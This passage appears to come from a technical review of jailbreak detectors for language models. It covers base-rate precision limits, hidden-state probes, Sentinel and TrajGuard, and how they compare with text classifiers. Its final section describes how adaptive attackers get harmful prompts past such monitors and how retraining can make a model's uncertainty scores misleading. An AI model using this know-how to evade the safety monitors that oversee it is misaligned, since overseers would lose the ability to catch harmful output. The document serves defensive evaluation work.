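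Even an operator with full access has to deal with how rare attacks are. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are harmless. The detector flags 90 attacks and 4,995 harmless prompts, so the share of flags that are real is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

This share is the detector's precision. If π is the proportion of attacks among all prompts, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

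precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Solving for f gives the highest false-positive rate that still allows a chosen precision:

f = [πd / (1 − π)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

With a detection rate of 90%, these are the limits:

| Proportion of attacks | 10% of flags real | 50% of flags real | 90% of flags real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.2% | 0.91% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.81% | 0.090% | 0.010% |
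| 1 in 10,000 | 0.081% | 0.0090% | 0.0010% |

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and at least half the flagged prompts should be attacks, a detector that catches about 90% of attacks may flag at most about one harmless prompt in 1,100, a false-positive rate of 0.09%. Catching every attack would raise that limit only to 0.10%.

The precision an operator needs depends on what happens after a flag. If the system blocks the reply, a precision of 50% means it blocks one harmless prompt for every attack it stops. If a flag only starts a slower check, the operator can accept many more false alarms. In the example above, suppose a second detector catches 95% of the attacks passed to it and flags 2% of the harmless prompts. It would then flag 85.5 attacks and 99.9 harmless prompts on average, raising precision from 1.8% to 46%. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes,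 but a harmless request in jailbreak format could easily trigger both.

Harmless prompts formatted like attacks could push the false-positive rate past the 0.09% limit on their own, even if they are uncommon. Park and colleagues' halting rule stopped 46% of such prompts. If they made up 1% of harmless traffic and the rule stopped no other harmless prompts, its overall false-positive rate would be 0.46%, about five times the limit.

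Many test sets are too small to show that a detector meets such a limit. If a detector flags none of n harmless prompts, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect result on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts therefore rules out only rates above 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would require about 3,300 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and those prompts would have to resemble the operator's real traffic.

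### Would hidden states or the text work better?

A company with full access to its model can read hidden states as well as probabilities. The obvious place to look is the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to start its reply. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied probes at this position in three open models, trained on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. Doda tested the probes on new harmful requests, both in plain form and inside jailbreak templates, and on harmless prompts from XSTest.

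The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged. The last two columns are for another method, which reads the hidden states at all the tokens of the user's message:

| Model | Plain harmful, last token | Jailbreaks, last token | XSTest, last token | Jailbreaks, all tokens | XSTest, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
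| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

The probes missed many jailbreaks containing requests that they mostly flagged when written plainly. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of the missed prompts. When he applied the same probe to the tokens of those requests, it flagged all 279 requests. The evidence was therefore present earlier in the prompt, but the probe did not detect it at the end.

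Taking the highest score at any token doesn't solve the problem, because that flagged all the jailbreaks and all the XSTest prompts. Doda instead used hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence as the visible result of a Markov chain whose states nobody can observe. He fitted one to the sequences of hidden states from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then compared how well each explained a new prompt:

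s = (1/T) [ln p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − ln p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

Here zₜ is a compressed version of the language model's hidden state at token t, and T is the number of tokens. The higher s is, the better the harmful model fits compared with the harmless one. Both were fitted only to plain prompts, so they could not have memorised the jailbreak templates. But Doda did not test harmless requests inside those templates, and he presents the method as a diagnosis rather than a finished defence.

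The result also matters for first-token measures, because evidence of harm can't affect the first token's probabilities if it has disappeared from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probes' failures don't prove that it has disappeared, since a probe trained on other data might still find it. However, giving the probes up to 16 times as much capacity did not reliably help, as detection of jailbreaks rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo.

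Another option is to read the last token at several layers. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, built a detector called Sentinel that combines hidden states from five to eight layers. They report that one group of disguises reduced the models' refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. A model's middle layers can therefore still contain evidence of harm when its output no longer shows it.

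Sentinel classified an average of 90.5% to 93.7% of prompts correctly across four test sets, depending on the model, compared with 58.3% for Llama Guard 3, which reads only text, and 82.4% for a text classifier for sexually explicit material. Sentinel's training favoured it in this comparison because its harmful examples came from a collection of explicit descriptions, and much of the test material was also explicit or violent. On the most varied test set, which includes tweets and requests for harmful instructions, the explicit-text classifier was about as accurate as Sentinel and ranked prompts better, with an AUC of 0.843 against 0.601 to 0.783 for Sentinel.

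A monitor can also wait for the reply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, used 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions to find the typical hidden states for each group. While the model writes, their system calculates

r = d_benign − d_harmful

where each d is the distance from the current hidden state to the centre of a group, adjusted for how widely the group is spread. The value of r rises as the reply moves towards the harmful group. TrajGuard averages it over eight layers and the last eight tokens, then smooths the result. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and the target model itself judges whether the text so far is safe. If it is, the score goes back to a safe value and the reply continues.

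These are the average success rates of 12 kinds of attack:

| Target model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard did best on three of the four models, and the text classifier Qwen3Guard came slightly ahead on Mistral. The text classifiers were at a disadvantage because they were given only the prompt, while TrajGuard also had access to the reply. This matters most for coded requests. Llama Guard 3 stopped none of the successful Cipher attacks, but TrajGuard could catch some of them once the model began to write an answer. TrajGuard stepped in after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks and after about 86 for DeepInception.

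TrajGuard's low false-alarm rate comes from its judge. On Vicuna, the full system stopped only 1.5 percentage points more XSTest prompts than the model refused on its own, while Llama Guard 3 added 8.4 points and Qwen3Guard 12.4. In an ablation test, the false-positive rate on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 points without the judge, but by 1.0 point with either the full system or the judge alone, checking every 40 tokens. Using the hidden states mainly saved time, cutting the delay per reply from 750 to 190 milliseconds. The test doesn't include attack success rates, so it doesn't show whether the hidden states also helped catch more attacks.

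Text classifiers need the least access, since they work even with a model that returns only text, and an operator can keep the same classifier after changing models. Hidden-state monitors need the model's weights or the developer's cooperation, and their advantage is clearest when a disguise hides the request from a text classifier. Output probabilities suit an operator who can get a list of likely tokens but not hidden states. Even then they may add little, because most of ProbGuard's improvement remained when it read only the chosen tokens.

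### Other models, languages and tasks

Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters, with limited exceptions. Steindl and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on three requests, and Candogan and colleagues' result for GPT-4 is based on 40 attacks. Liu, He and colleagues report that Sentinel was over 90% accurate on Qwen2.5-72B, but their main comparison covers six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They leave open whether the method works on much larger models or on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

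Changing the model can even reverse a signal, as happened with first-token confidence on Vicuna. An operator therefore needs to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and a provider can change a commercial model even when its customers haven't chosen to switch.

Most tests also use English. Park and colleagues' word lists are in English, and SelfGrader had trouble with harmful requests in Bengali. Liu, He and colleagues leave multilingual tests to future work.

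Decoder settings can change a score even when the model and prompt stay the same. SENTRY, for example, averages −ln p over the first ten chosen tokens. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.7, greedy decoding picks it and adds 0.36 to the sum. Sampling may instead pick a token with a probability of 0.05, which adds 3.00. If all ten tokens have equal weight, this one draw raises the score by 0.26, nearly as much as the gap of 0.29 between typical harmless prompts and jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B. A threshold chosen with greedy decoding could therefore cause many false alarms with sampling.

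Methods vary widely in how well they handle long conversations. Park and colleagues' halting rule prevented none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks. TrajGuard cut the success rate of ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, from 68–85% to 5–14%. Sentinel classified 97.0% of a set of multi-turn conversations correctly without extra training, but the harmless and harmful conversations came from different collections, so it may have relied on differences in style.

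Liu, He and colleagues also describe agents that use tools and plan over many steps as an open challenge. An agent's output often begins with the fixed format of a command, which leaves little room for a choice between "Sorry" and "Sure". The same command can also be harmless on a test computer and harmful on a customer's. False alarms add up as well. If a detector checks each of 200 steps and has a false-positive rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is

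1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

if the errors are independent. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.005%. OpenAI does monitor agents that run on GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, and its checks can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. Its changelog doesn't specify whether they use token probabilities.

### Opponents who know about the detector

Standard attacks such as GCG are designed to fool the model, not a detector. Candogan et al. and Huang et al. tested their methods on attacks of this kind, so their detection rates apply to attackers who aren't trying to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to get a harmful answer that also received a score that looks safe.

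A model's probabilities may not remain a reliable sign of its behaviour. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, showed that someone who can retrain a model can change how uncertain it appears without changing its preferred answer. They tested multiple-choice questions, not refusals, and an ordinary user can't retrain a commercial model. But an operator who downloads an altered model could get misleading scores from a detector that worked well on the original.

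Liu, He and colleagues tested Sentinel against an attacker who knew its design, trained parameters and threshold. A version that read a single layer failed every time. The full version held up better, but the attacker still got up to 58% of harmful prompts past it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claims that Sentinel stays above 94% accuracy under such attacks and makes them effectively infeasible. The model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the detector, so the share of attacks that produce a harmful reply could be lower than 58%.

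They also report a stricter test, in which the opponent consistently failed to fool the detector while keeping the model's hidden states close to those of a refusal. The extra condition made the attack harder, and a real attacker could ignore it, so the failure doesn't make the 58% result less worrying.

TrajGuard has not passed a comparable test. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of the system could in theory avoid detection, and call this an open challenge for all defences based on hidden states. Doda also leaves adaptive attacks to future work.
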